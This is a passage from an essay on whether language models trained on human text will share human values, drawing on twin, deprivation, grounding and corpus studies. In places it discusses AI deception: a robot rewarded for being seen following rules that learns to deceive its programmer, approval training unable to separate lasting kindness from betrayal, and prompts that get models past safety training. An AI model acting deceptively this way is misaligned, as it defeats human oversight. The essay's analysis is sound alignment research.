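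*Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values. The statistically significant estimates of heritability ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, and the effects of the shared family environment were generally weaker. The range is too wide to rely on any single figure, but the finding that family resemblance comes more from genes than from the home seems fairly solid for most values.

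Religion is a partial exception. Uzefovsky and colleagues cite a study by Button and colleagues in which the shared environment accounted for 44% of the differences in religious values among adolescents and 37% among young adults. This isn't surprising, since parents usually decide whether a child goes to a church, a mosque or neither.

In the same study, the heritability of religious values rose from 29% in adolescence to 41% in young adulthood. Miller thinks rises like this count against shard theory, because he takes the theory to imply that genes have their effect early and upbringing then takes over. Byrnes expected the rise. He imagines a woman, Alice, whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing, but who grows up without hearing any. As an adult she meets more people, reads more books and eventually finds the ideas that suit her. People with similar reward systems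 can drift towards similar lives in this way, and the effect should get stronger as they gain freedom to choose. Byrnes also thinks that the reward system itself changes with age, most obviously at puberty.

Miller's figures are therefore compatible with shard theory, at least as Pope and Byrnes understand it. But the figures count against the common belief that children get their values from how their parents raise them. The large remainder isn't evidence for that belief, because it includes friends, accidents, careless answers on questionnaires, and probably chance events in the growth of the brain, which aren't learning.

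### Why heritability can't settle the premise

Heritability describes differences among the people in a study, not what they have in common. Nearly everyone is born with two legs because of their genes, but most people with fewer lost a leg through an accident or illness. The heritability of leg number is therefore close to zero.

Values could work the same way. Suppose a person's concern for others is *d* × *u*, where *d* is the strength of an inborn social drive and *u* is the quality of their upbringing from 0 to 10. If *d* is 1 for everybody, all differences in concern come from upbringing, and a twin study will find a heritability of zero. Concern still depends on the inborn drive, because a learner with a *d* of 0 will have no concern for others even with an upbringing of 10. A researcher who saw only the twin study might miss this and conclude that concern for others is entirely a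 matter of upbringing.

A high heritability would be no more informative about a machine without human drives. It would show that genetic differences between people help explain differences in their values, in the environments where they live. The machine might still become kind through some process that no human goes through. Twin studies also miss the effects of upbringing that everyone shares, because they measure differences between people. Kandler and colleagues found that both children and parents rated benevolence highly and power low, and they suggest that societies may teach this ranking to nearly everybody. If so, teaching had a large effect that wouldn't appear in the variance.

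To predict what a language model will value, we would need to know which drives people share and what those drives contribute to human values. We could not learn this from even perfect twin data.

### Approval Reward

Byrnes has tried to work out what those drives are. He thinks there are dozens. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* concentrates on one, which he calls Approval Reward. It is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. It feels good when the other person seems pleased and bad when she seems unhappy. The reward then extends to times when she is absent and one only imagines what she would think.

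Byrnes thinks this drive operates thousands of times a day and underlies much of morality. It leads people to pick up the norms around them, to take pride in following them when nobody is watching, and to shun those who break them. He also uses it to explain long-term plans. An 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor in 15 years has never felt the rewards of being a doctor. He argues that she keeps going because of the pride she feels now, when she tells her friends about the plan or imagines telling them.

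Byrnes thinks an ordinary reward for good behaviour would not have this effect. Suppose a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever he sees a robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want to be seen following the rules, which it could also achieve by deceiving the programmer. Human approval works differently because the brain's reward circuits respond to the person's own thoughts. A man thinking of cheating can feel ashamed before he does anything, just from imagining what a friend would think of him.

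Byrnes's account of an innate drive for approval is a plausible description of ordinary life, but the biology behind it is unconfirmed. He traces the drive to small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, but he calls these groups hypothesised and says nobody knows all the details of how the drive works. The love of approval could also be learned. Babies find that smiling adults bring milk and comfort, so they might come to like smiles for the same reason they come to like the sight of a bottle.

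Psychologists have a related dispute about norms. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes argues that during childhood, culture builds specialised mechanisms for dealing with rules out of general abilities that many species have. The leading theory, which she opposes, is that people inherit these mechanisms genetically. If she is right, less of morality is inborn than many evolutionary psychologists think. Her view is still compatible with an inborn drive for approval, because that drive is general rather than specialised for rules. Culture could use it to teach almost any rule.

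Early experiments suggested that babies have a more specific moral sense, but a much larger study did not find the same preference. In 2007, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed infants a figure struggling to climb a hill while one character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the infants could reach for one of the two characters, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper. A consortium called ManyBabies later repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories, and 49% of the 567 infants in the final analysis chose the helper, which is what one would expect if they chose at random.

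The larger result deserves much more weight. It removes much of the support for the idea that babies are born preferring helpful characters, though the preference could be weak, develop later, or appear only in other tests. It hardly affects Approval Reward, which concerns how people feel about someone who is paying attention to them and doesn't require a baby to judge how two strangers treat each other.

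### Whether kindness needs particular drives

Viteri expected that needing to cooperate would give even octopuses reasonably human values. In his 2022 essay *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues nearly the opposite, that human kindness was a product of particular circumstances. Our ancestors lived among relatives and rough equals whom they had to deal with repeatedly, and they understood other people partly by using their own minds as a model. Evolution gave them feelings that made them cooperate under those conditions. A different mind, he argues, could instead get the benefits of cooperation by calculating when it is useful.

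Byrnes makes a similar point about his own theory. A selfish planner could get any benefit of Approval Reward by faking the drive only when that was useful. In people, evolution made approval enjoyable for its own sake.

This is a good objection to Viteri's octopus example, because a need to cooperate doesn't determine the motive for cooperating. Its implications for a language model are less clear, because evolution had to produce kindness without examples to copy, whereas a model trained on human text has an enormous number of them.

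Sociopathy might seem to give Byrnes direct evidence that drives matter. He says humans have Approval Reward, "arguably apart from some sociopaths", which fits his example to Viteri of a sociopath's brain. Many sociopaths go to the same schools as everyone else and know the rules well enough to exploit them. If they lack a social drive, they show that living in a society and understanding its values doesn't make a person share them.

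"Sociopath" is a loose term. The nearest psychiatric diagnosis, antisocial personality disorder, relies heavily on a record of lying, aggression and lawbreaking, which people can acquire for many reasons, including a violent childhood. Research on callous-unemotional traits, meaning a lack of guilt and of concern for others' feelings, is more useful here.

In 2005, Viding and colleagues studied callous traits in seven-year-old twins in Britain. They estimated that genes accounted for about two-thirds of the difference between extremely callous children and the rest, and they found no effect of the shared environment. So an inborn difference very likely contributes to callousness. But the genes involved might affect fearfulness or attention instead of a drive for approval, and researchers can't determine which from a twin study.

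Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of psychopathic offenders while they watched films of hands touching each other kindly or painfully. The offenders' brains responded less than other men's did, but the difference became much smaller when the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the films felt. Apparently they can share others' feelings to some extent but don't do so spontaneously. That would still be a difference in starting structure, though a subtler one than having no social drive.

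Adoption studies separate genes from upbringing more cleanly. Hyde and colleagues (2016) followed children adopted soon after birth. Those whose biological mothers had a history of severe antisocial behaviour were more callous at 27 months. But this link largely disappeared when the adoptive mother gave a lot of praise and encouragement, so good parenting offset the inborn risk, at least in toddlers.

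I think the sociopathy argument shows less than Byrnes suggests. It is fairly good evidence that inborn differences affect how much people care about each other, but nobody has shown that sociopaths learn normally and are missing just one reward.

### Deprivation and indoctrination

Unlike sociopaths, who have unusual drives but often ordinary upbringings, children in Romania's orphanages had ordinary drives and a terrible upbringing. For the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, American researchers recruited 136 children aged 6 to 31 months who lived in institutions, where a few staff on changing shifts looked after many children. They randomly assigned half to foster families and compared both groups with children who had always lived with their own parents.

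At three and a half years, about 49% of the fostered children were securely attached to their caregiver, compared with about 18% of those assigned to stay in institutions and 65% of those who had never lived in one. At about 12, the children who had started life in institutions were more callous on average than the others. Among the boys, those assigned to foster care were less callous than those who weren't, but the girls showed no such effect.

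Because the researchers assigned the children at random, the project is strong evidence that upbringing affects how people relate to others. Upbringing may also affect how much they care about others. The project also shows why twin studies can make the home look unimportant. Few families in those studies treat children as badly as the institutions did, so the studies don't measure what happens when ordinary care is missing. The project supports the first premise insofar as it shows that inborn drives aren't enough without experience, but it can't show whether experience would be enough without the drives, since all the children had them.

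Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of the Soviet Union to argue that upbringing has limits. The state hoped to produce a New Soviet Man, who would work selflessly for the community. It controlled the schools, the newspapers and most careers, and it had decades to try, but Soviet citizens went on favouring themselves and their families. They conclude that human nature did not change as the state wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's response to training to depend on its own internal structure, which would be much less familiar to its teachers than a child's is.

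The example is weaker than the Romanian experiment because there was no comparison group and the state's lessons conflicted with daily life. A citizen who heard about selflessness at school and then had to use connections to get decent meat learned from both. Communist rule did change some values. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) found that after German reunification, East Germans were much more likely than West Germans to want the state to provide for people, and they estimated that the gap would take one to two generations to close.

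A society can change what people think a government owes them more easily than it can stop them from favouring their own children. This fits the view that experience supplies much of the content of human values, within limits set by inborn drives. A language model has no children and did not inherit the drives that made Soviet citizens resist indoctrination, so it might be easier to indoctrinate than they were, or it might resist in ways that nobody has thought to look for.

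## What a child takes in and what a text corpus contains

A learner can learn only from the input it receives, whatever innate drives it has. The second premise, that models and people share an environment, is easiest to test by comparing their inputs, because researchers can measure what a child hears and what a corpus contains.

### How much language each one gets

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026), a paper on how language models come to read and write, puts the number of words a child has encountered by age 13 at about 100 million, with a likely range of 50 to 200 million. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports on a contest to train language models on 100 million words or fewer. It gives a rate of 2 to 7 million words a year, or 26 to 91 million by age 13. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate of about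 350 million words by college age, and the increase presumably comes from reading.

Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. At 1.3 tokens per word, the conversion used in *Reading Without a Reader*, that is 12 trillion words, or 120,000 times the child's 100 million. Estimates for the child vary, so the ratio could be anywhere from 60,000 to 240,000. At the same pace, a child would need about 1.6 million years to hear as many words. Popular accounts sometimes understate the gap. Fyshe (2025), in *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies*, writes that models train on more than a trillion words, 1,000 times what a typical 13-year-old has experienced. If the child has heard 100 million words, a trillion is 10,000 times as many.

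If a model's training text included everything a child hears, the model would have had the child's verbal environment along with many others. A huge difference in quantity alone is therefore no reason to reject the premise that the two learn from the same environment. But the child's part would be a tiny share of the model's text. Even the BabyLM corpus, which was meant to resemble a child's input, drew only about 40% of its text from sources intended or suitable for children.

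The ratio also suggests that children get much more out of each word. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, studied this with parents' reports of which words 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old could say. In his model, the probability that a child says a particular word depends on the child's ability, θ, and the word's difficulty, δ:

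*P* = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

Ability grows with the child's age *t*:

θ(*t*) = ξ + κ ln(*t*/*a*₀) + ln *H*

Here ξ is how efficiently the child learns, *a*₀ is a reference age, and *H* is a constant for waking hours. An hour of talk counts the same at any age if κ is 1, and later hours count more as κ rises above 1. The odds that the child says the word, *P*/(1 − *P*), are proportional to *t* raised to the power κ. A κ of 1 would raise those odds by a third between 18 and 24 months. Frank's estimates of κ for five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and a κ of 10.6 would multiply the odds by about 21 over the same six months.

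Frank then trained small language models of the GPT-2 design on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. The comparable figure for the models was close to 1. He notes that a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, whereas a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. He suggests that memory and processing speed improve as children mature, and that they use the language they already have to interpret what they hear next. He has not shown which of these causes the acceleration, and parents' reports partly measure how talkative a child is.

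Nobody has fitted a curve like this to the learning of values. If moral learning speeds up in a similar way, one remark about unfairness could teach a six-year-old a lot, because she already understands much about the people involved. Word counts would then be a poor measure of how much moral education a child or a language model gets.

Children and models also learn different words first. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2021) compared the order in which children and four small models learned 611 common words. Word frequency explained 91 to 94% of the variation in when the models learned a word, but about 1% in children, partly because children hear words like "the" constantly and start saying them late. Children learned words for concrete things earlier, but the models did not. Fyshe gives "mommy", "hi" and "yum yum" as typical first words for a baby, and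 "on", "you" and "his" for a language model.

These were small models, trained on books and encyclopedia articles rather than speech to children. Still, the contrast makes sense, because a baby's drives and senses direct its attention to its caregivers and food, and so to a small part of the talk around it. Pretraining gives a model no such reason to prefer "mommy" to "his". Even with the same transcript, a child and a model would learn different parts of it first.

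### How far words can replace the senses

A text corpus contains no faces, smells, pain or hunger, but it does contain an enormous number of descriptions of them. People born blind provide a natural test of how much descriptions can convey, since they learn about colours and distant animals largely from what others tell them.

Blind people learn a great deal this way. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that Kim and colleagues found that blind and sighted people agree that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. In a study by Connolly and colleagues, most of the blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, but they did not use colour when sorting them into groups.

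*Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found the same mixture of broad agreement and differences in detail. Blind and sighted people differed most over animals, which people seldom handle. When asked to gesture silently, blind people made a gesture less often than sighted people for animals and for objects that people don't handle, but about as often for objects that people do handle. Even for an object like a banana, sighted people often made several gestures, while blind people typically made one. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that blind people judge the similarity of birds differently from sighted people, but that their brains have networks specialised for living things, much as sighted people's do. So losing a sense changes the details of a person's concepts but leaves most of their structure in place.

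This gives the second premise some support, but a blind child lacks only sight. She can still feel the weight of a cat and the warmth of its fur, and she feels hunger and pain. We therefore can't infer from blind children what would happen to a learner that had only the descriptions.

Language models learned only from text until developers began to add images. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models from OpenAI and Google to rate about 4,442 words on scales that people had already used. Some scales concerned how pleasant or exciting a word is, and others concerned how much people experience the thing by smell or touch, or with movements of the hands or torso. For each model and scale, Xu and colleagues checked whether the model agreed with individual people less than those people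 agreed with one another. They found no sign that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons on the scales that did not mention the senses or movement, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales, and 2 of 20 on the movement scales.

GPT-4 accounted for all of those last six. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had both trained on images, and they did better than the text-only models on scales related to vision. GPT-4 was also stronger than GPT-3.5 in other ways, so images may not explain all of its advantage.

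In an independent commentary, *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) take the results to mean that language alone gives an impoverished picture of things people know through their bodies. They also point out that models can recover far more from language than psychologists used to assume, and that nobody knows how much sensory experience language already contains. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a recent experiment in which further training on a sample of human ratings substantially improved a model's sensory judgments. Perhaps the model already had much of the information and needed only a little more training to use it.

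The scales on which the models did well may matter most for values, because whether a word is pleasant or upsetting has more to do with morality than whether people experience it with their torso. A defender of the second premise could fairly say that text loses mainly the parts of experience that values don't depend on.

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models the same instructions that psychologists had given to people. For each of 293 abstract nouns, the model had to list four properties, situations or associations that came to mind. A person who hears "art" might think of a painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, produced far more associated words than people do and far fewer emotions and inner states. Across the nouns, the best model's pattern of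 answers had a correlation of 0.37 with the human pattern, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. In a second experiment, with 236 other abstract words, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.91. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

The gap nearly closed when Chlapanis and colleagues asked the models to rate words directly on 14 dimensions, including emotion and morality. The best model reached 0.76, compared with about 0.89 between people, and larger models did better. So the models have most of the relevant information, but it seldom appears in their responses unless someone asks for it. This is somewhat like the blind participants who could name a vegetable's colour but didn't sort by it.

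This matters to the argument from human data because a value has to influence what a learner does even when nobody has raised the subject. But listing associations is very different from making a choice. The models were also finished products rather than base models, and an assistant might list synonyms simply because it has learned to give tidy, dictionary-like answers. Someone would have to repeat the experiment on base models to find out how much of the gap comes from the text.

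Pain and hunger are a harder case than colour. Pope compared brains with language models because both learn by prediction. The blog essay *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* replies that even if people do nothing but predict, they predict very different things, including their own movements and the internal states that keep a body alive. A corpus contains accounts of such states, mostly by people who were well enough to write. Cameras and microphones can supply some of the missing sights and sounds. A sensor could supply a damage signal, but a predictor would treat it as more evidence about what comes next, as it treated the hunger signal in the household example.

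### What comes first

A child experiences care and play long before she encounters argument and law. Her parents feed and hold her for about a year before she says a word. She fights over toys at nursery, and if she ever reads a court judgment, it will probably be after she has left school.

*The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child* (Luo, Li and Deng, 2025) argues that the order in which abilities are learned matters for reasoning. Babies understand something about objects, number and other people before they can talk, and they build harder abilities, including language, on top of that. Language models acquire all their abilities through language. Luo and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, came close to people at understanding intentions, which children manage at six or seven at the earliest. The same model did badly at working out how a scene looks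 from somebody else's position, which some children can do at three. The tests involved models that are now old, and they used pictures and videos, so the failures may have more to do with poor vision than with learning things in the wrong order.

A training corpus usually reaches the model in shuffled order, so a technical manual may come a month before a nursery rhyme. Fyshe compares this to sitting a baby in front of a browser that opens random web pages all day.

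Language models still learn some things before others. Chang and Bergen found that their models first learned how common each word is, then which words tend to follow which, and only later made subtler predictions. What a model learns early depends on how much it helps prediction and how easy it is to pick up. Carlsmith points out that language models learn what honesty means very early, but they may already have processed billions of words of every kind by then. A model would therefore form its idea of honesty from fraud trials and poker manuals as well as bedtime stories. A child usually has a few years of being told the truth, and of getting into trouble for lying, before she hears about bluffing in poker.

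Putting simple material first apparently doesn't help models learn language. Frank cites experiments in which sorting children's input by age or simplicity failed to improve models, and studies which found that parents don't adjust their speech closely to a child's level. Fyshe gives more importance to the way adults talk to babies, with short sentences, a sing-song voice and exaggerated faces. These views are compatible, because parents can simplify their speech in general without closely tracking the child's progress.

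Those experiments measured skill with language, and order might matter more for values. In Scott Alexander's example, a five-year-old comes to reject stealing only because he learns the rule while he is still too clumsy to get away with breaking it. A model trained on a shuffled corpus has no such period, because from the first days of training it has to predict stories about thieves who got caught and thieves who got away with it. If Alexander is right, ordinary pretraining doesn't reproduce the conditions that give the child his aversion to stealing. Developers could reorder or rewrite the text, but the vocabulary experiments provide little evidence about whether that would change a model's values.

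### Who writes, and what they leave out

Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* that every training corpus samples particular varieties of language, although people often describe such a corpus as the writing of humanity. A variety depends on who produced the text, in what situation, and when. Developers collect text that is easy to get in bulk and rarely describe which varieties it contains. Grieve and colleagues are mainly worried that models will serve some social groups badly or repeat stereotypes about them, but the same point applies to values, because a model learns about the people who wrote its training text, in the situations in which they wrote it.

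Pretraining adds up the loss over tokens, so a writer's influence grows roughly with the amount she writes, unless the developers filter the text or change how often it appears. Suppose ten people in a village of a hundred write 90% of its messages. A model trained on the messages will mostly learn to predict what those ten write, and its information about the other ninety will come largely from what the ten write about them. A child in the village might spend every day with a grandmother who has never written anything, and learn more from her than from all ten.

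Small children don't write, and they are a large part of other children's lives. *Children Learn Best From Their Peers* reports on recordings from the Shipibo-Konibo, an indigenous people of the Peruvian Amazon. In an average hour, a child there heard 3.9 minutes of speech directed at her, and 1.8 of those minutes came from other children. She also heard 16.3 minutes of talk between other people. Much of what children teach one another, such as whose turn it is and what happens to a cheat, gets into a corpus only when an adult remembers, invents or transcribes it.

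Writing might make up for this by containing more explicit morality than talk does. The best measurements of everyday talk come from *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* (Atari, Mehl and colleagues, 2023). In a survey, 581 Americans estimated that, on average, about 21.5% of their conversation touched on morality. The phones of 542 other Americans recorded short snippets of sound at random through the day. Trained annotators read all 50,961 transcripts and found moral content in 4.7%. They used a generous definition that covered care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, as well as general words like "wrong". For example, telling someone "I love you" counted as care.

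Atari and colleagues ran a classifier over 111,886 private Facebook posts and found moral content in 2.2%. Nearly half of that content concerned fairness and cheating, whereas care was the most common moral theme in the speech recordings. So at least one kind of online text has less moral content than speech, and a different mix of moral themes.

These percentages are rough. The people recorded included cancer patients with their partners, and adults who had recently separated from a spouse. The classifier learned from the labels of annotators who disagreed a good deal about which Facebook posts were moral. Private posts are only a small part of what people put online. Atari and colleagues did not measure public posts, but they suggest that public platforms may exaggerate moral rhetoric, because moral words help a post to spread and politicians and campaigners write for a large audience.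 Their 2.2% is therefore not a good estimate of the moral content of a training corpus, which could well be several times higher.

Talk may also be a poor measure of how often morality comes up in life. In an earlier study by Hofmann and colleagues, people surveyed on several days reported something moral or immoral in 28.9% of the episodes they described. That figure is probably somewhat inflated, since the questions made people look for moral events. But some of it must be real, because people do many decent things without commenting on them.

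Text corpora are subject to reporting bias, because people write down what is surprising and leave out what everyone takes for granted. Suppose 1,000 people each walk past an unattended wallet, and one of them takes it. If people write about one theft in ten, but only about one in 100,000 of the occasions when somebody leaves a wallet alone, the theft produces an average of 0.1 written accounts and the 999 honest acts together produce about 0.01. About ten out of every eleven accounts will then describe a theft, even though 99.9% of the people were honest. Atari and colleagues raise a similar possibility about societies with strict norms. Where everyone expects certain behaviour, people may talk only about violations and about good deeds that require unusual sacrifice.

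Written accounts of wallet theft treat it as wrong and unexpected, so a capable model won't conclude from them that nearly everybody steals wallets. But it has to infer ordinary honesty from how people react to theft, whereas a child watches adults leave each other's things alone every day.

### Values as a written record

A defender of the argument from human data can accept nearly all of this and still say that it compares the wrong things. On this view, human values are a body of judgments about cruelty, promises, property and much else that people have built up over centuries. No child works them out from her own experience, and each takes in only a small and rather accidental part of them. Few parents discuss with their children how an army should treat its prisoners. Most people who condemn slavery have never knowingly met a slave and got their opinion from lessons, books and films.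 A corpus contains court rulings, sermons, novels and letters to advice columns from many countries, so it may convey human values better than any one upbringing.

This is a good reply, and the quantities support it. Applying the 4.7% from the recordings to a child's 100 million words gives 4.7 million words of talk with some moral content. Even at the low Facebook rate of 2.2%, a corpus of 12 trillion words would contain about 260 billion, some 56,000 times as many. The calculation treats percentages of snippets and posts as percentages of words, and it assumes that children hear the same mix of talk as adults, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Even then, the model would have read thousands of times more about right and wrong than a 13-year-old has heard. The studies of blind people also support the reply, because they show that people can learn a lot from words about things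 they will never perceive.

The written record contains conflicting moral views, including defences of slavery and of nearly everything else that people have ever condemned. A child grows up among people who hold only some of these views, and she mostly ends up with views close to theirs, whereas a model has to predict text expressing all of them. The record isn't neutral on slavery, since recent writing condemns it almost without exception and there is far more of it than older writing. But on questions that still divide people, such as abortion or how much we owe strangers, training on more text improves a model's knowledge of the positions without settling which one it will take.

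The reply also depends on people writing their values down, but people practise some values without stating them. For example, a host pretends not to notice that a guest has broken a glass. A man helps his proud neighbour carry the shopping and pretends he was going that way anyway. A tired mother answers the fifth question in a row about where the moon goes. Few people would mention any of this if a researcher asked about their values, but most would think less of someone who never did such things.

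Text contains more evidence of unstated values than one might expect. Novelists describe tact in detail, often without naming it. People also write long complaints when somebody breaks an unstated rule, for example by reading a diary left open on a table, and others reply with their views of who was at fault. An unstated value can leave plenty of evidence if people violate it often enough. Values that hardly anyone violates leave less, though a model may not need much evidence about those.

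Text conveys less well how much people will give up to act on a value. Nearly everyone who writes about honesty recommends it, but a shopkeeper's children see in the shop how much money she will lose rather than lie to a customer. Atari and colleagues similarly warn that talk can't measure whether people give to charity or cheat on their taxes. Some of this behaviour reaches the corpus through tax statistics, economic experiments and honest memoirs, but these sources cover only a few kinds of choice, mostly ones that involve money and that a researcher or an official had some reason to record.

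A model that learned from text how much weight people give each value could be wrong in either direction. It might be more high-minded than people are, because they write down their ideals, or more cynical, because they write down each other's failures. A more high-minded model would not resemble people in the way that proponents of the argument from human data expect, though some readers might consider it an improvement. It could also be dangerous if it were powerful, because people who accept a strict principle in writing often rely on everyone's willingness to bend it.

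Researchers could test whether text captures how much weight people give their values by recording what people actually give up in everyday situations they seldom write about, then asking a base model to predict it. Accurate predictions would show that the written record contains those weights, but not that the model gives the values the same weight in its own choices.

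## Predicting what people say and living among them

Even a corpus that recorded exactly how much people will give up for each of their values would come from people whose values had already formed. By the time a woman writes a letter of apology, she has spent decades learning when she owes an apology and what happens if she doesn't give it. A model in pretraining is trained on the letter. Her son, who has just put a ball through a neighbour's window, has to cross the road and apologise in his own words. If he blames another boy and the neighbour finds out, the neighbour may not let him walk her dog again.

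When a boy answers someone in a conversation, his answer affects what happens to him next, including whether he keeps a friend. A language model is trained to predict the words of every speaker in turn, and a wrong prediction has no such social consequences for it.

*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) describes a similar difference as one between seeing and doing. In standard notation, P(Y | X) is the probability of Y when one observes X, and P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y when one causes X. A toddler who keeps pulling cats' tails learns how likely a cat is to scratch when he does so, whereas someone who only reads about toddlers and cats learns how often cats in stories scratch when their tails are pulled. The cats in stories may be more bad-tempered than most. The paper adds that a system built to predict the effects of actions can still learn false connections if it only observes.

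Coming late to the exchange could also be an advantage. The letter contains the result of the woman's upbringing, and a model can learn to write such letters without having that upbringing. Similarly, a pupil can copy the right answers to a test without learning to do the sums, which works as long as later tests have the same questions.

### How pretraining turns speech into behaviour

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour, a process with no counterpart in the brain. When the next letter in a document is an "a", training makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context. A person who hears somebody speak also learns to predict the sounds, but predicting a sound is different from sending a command to one's own mouth, and Byrnes sees no straightforward way to translate one into the other.

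A base model doesn't need a motive to imitate people. People also imitate each other, but Byrnes thinks they do it because they want to, consciously or not, and that this desire always comes ultimately from the brain's reward signals. For example, a teenager is more likely to take up skateboarding if someone she admires does it, and less likely if someone she despises does.

Byrnes's "always" may be too strong, since people yawn when others yawn, and some pick up the accent of a town they dislike. He could attribute these to unconscious wants, but that would make his claim hard to test. Still, he is surely right that people are selective about whom they copy and that base models aren't.

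He also imagines seeing a man called Ahmed wait in a queue and get ice cream. Observers with no innate social drives would learn what Ahmed wants and how to get ice cream, but would join the queue only if they already liked ice cream. Most people would also feel sorry for Ahmed if he looked sad, or look down on him if they thought queuing was for losers.

A pretrained model differs from both kinds of observer because it gets human-like conduct without human drives. Training on text about queues makes it produce the words of people who queue, whether or not it wants anything. Byrnes credits this mechanism with most of the good behaviour of present models. He argues that kind behaviour in human writing seldom turns into callous betrayal as soon as circumstances change, so a model that imitates the writing will mostly produce kindness that lasts. Training on people's approval then removes rudeness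 and rambling, but it can't separate lasting kindness from kindness that precedes a betrayal, because both look the same to the person giving approval. The ratio between the two therefore stays roughly what it was in human text.

Byrnes illustrates this with pie charts that he calls oversimplified, and nobody has measured the ratio. Much of the corpus is fiction, as he points out, and betrayal is probably much more common in novels than in most people's lives. He also accepts that models sometimes generalise in ways that people would not, for example when an odd prompt gets a model to ignore its safety training.

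He estimates that imitation explains 99% of why a current model produces a skilful output, and supports this with invented figures for a hard mathematical proof. A model with random weights might write the correct proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, and later training raises it to 30%. Measured in bits, or doublings of the probability, pretraining contributes log₂(10⁴⁷) ≈ 156 and later training contributes log₂(300) ≈ 8. Pretraining's share is therefore 95%, slightly less than his estimate of 99%.

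But a small share of the bits can have a large effect on a model's behavior. If a base model could produce any of 300 equally likely characters, multiplying one character's probability by 300 is enough to make it dominate. Pretraining might therefore supply nearly all of a model's abilities while later training determines whose values it acts on. Byrnes expects imitation to matter less as developers reward models more for success at tasks.

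### Reasons that the text leaves out

People act on things they know, feel and want, and often write down only the action. This causes a problem for a model that learns from the record and then has to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one hiding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one. A model learns from the expert's choices without seeing what the expert knew.

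The same thing can happen with a writer. Suppose a food critic looks into the kitchen of every restaurant she reviews. Half the kitchens are clean and half are dirty, so looking gives her exactly one bit of information. She recommends the restaurants with clean kitchens and warns readers off the others. The newspaper never prints what she saw in the kitchen, but below each verdict it prints the result of a health inspection done a week later, which always agrees with her.

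A model trained on these columns can't predict the verdict, so it gives each possible verdict a probability of one half. Once it has the verdict, it predicts the inspector's finding with certainty and is always right. A larger model or a longer archive could not improve these predictions.

Now the model writes a column about a new restaurant. It picks a verdict at random, and suppose it picks "recommended". In every column it has read, that word came from somebody who had seen a clean kitchen. If the model treats its own word as the same kind of evidence, Bayes' rule gives

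P(clean | recommended) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The model's choice had nothing to do with the kitchen, however, so the correct probability is

P(clean | do(recommended)) = ½

The model will go on to describe a successful inspection with complete confidence, and it will be wrong half the time.

In a longer example, Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice between five options over twenty rounds. The best option paid out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. A model that treated its own past choices as evidence settled mostly on a wrong option in two of the three runs they published. When the model learned only from the payouts, it tried more options and was mostly choosing the best one by the end of all three runs. They compare this with the brain, which sends a copy of each motor command to its sensory areas. The copy keeps the brain from mistaking its own movements for outside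 events, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

With language models, the missing information can be the writer's intention or emotional state. Suppose a man finds a purse in a café and hands it in. He may be honest, or he may have noticed a camera. If the text doesn't mention the camera, a reader can't tell which. If 80% of the men who hand in a purse in such stories are honest, and the rest would keep one they found on an empty street, a model should predict an 80% chance that the man hands in a second purse he finds there.

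That is a good prediction about a group of men, but it is an odd policy for one agent, because each man in the stories would return a purse every time or never, rather than on four empty streets out of five. A model that acts on the prediction reproduces the behaviour of a mixed crowd without having any of its members' reasons. A boy who hands in a purse has a motive, though he may not understand it, and he will still have it when he finds the next purse.

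The model can be mistaken about the kitchen only because the kitchen is already clean or dirty before the model writes anything. But nothing settles an invented man's motive until the model writes the story. Ortega and colleagues note that if the action comes first in the chain of causes, choosing the action fixes the hidden fact. So the model makes no error if it has the man return a purse on an empty street and then treats him as honest. The habit that leads a model into false beliefs about restaurants could therefore help it keep to one character, good or bad, during a conversation.

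How much this matters depends on how often the text reveals the hidden reason. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be negligible when the text usually reveals it, and novels and memoirs are full of stated motives. Further training can also help. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) proved in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that, for a simple class of games, repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions eliminates these false inferences, and they got similar results with small models. In the critic's case, the model would write verdicts, see the inspector disagree with half of them, and learn that its recommendations are worthless as evidence. Assistants go through roughly this kind of training, so the problem is probably smaller in them than in base models.

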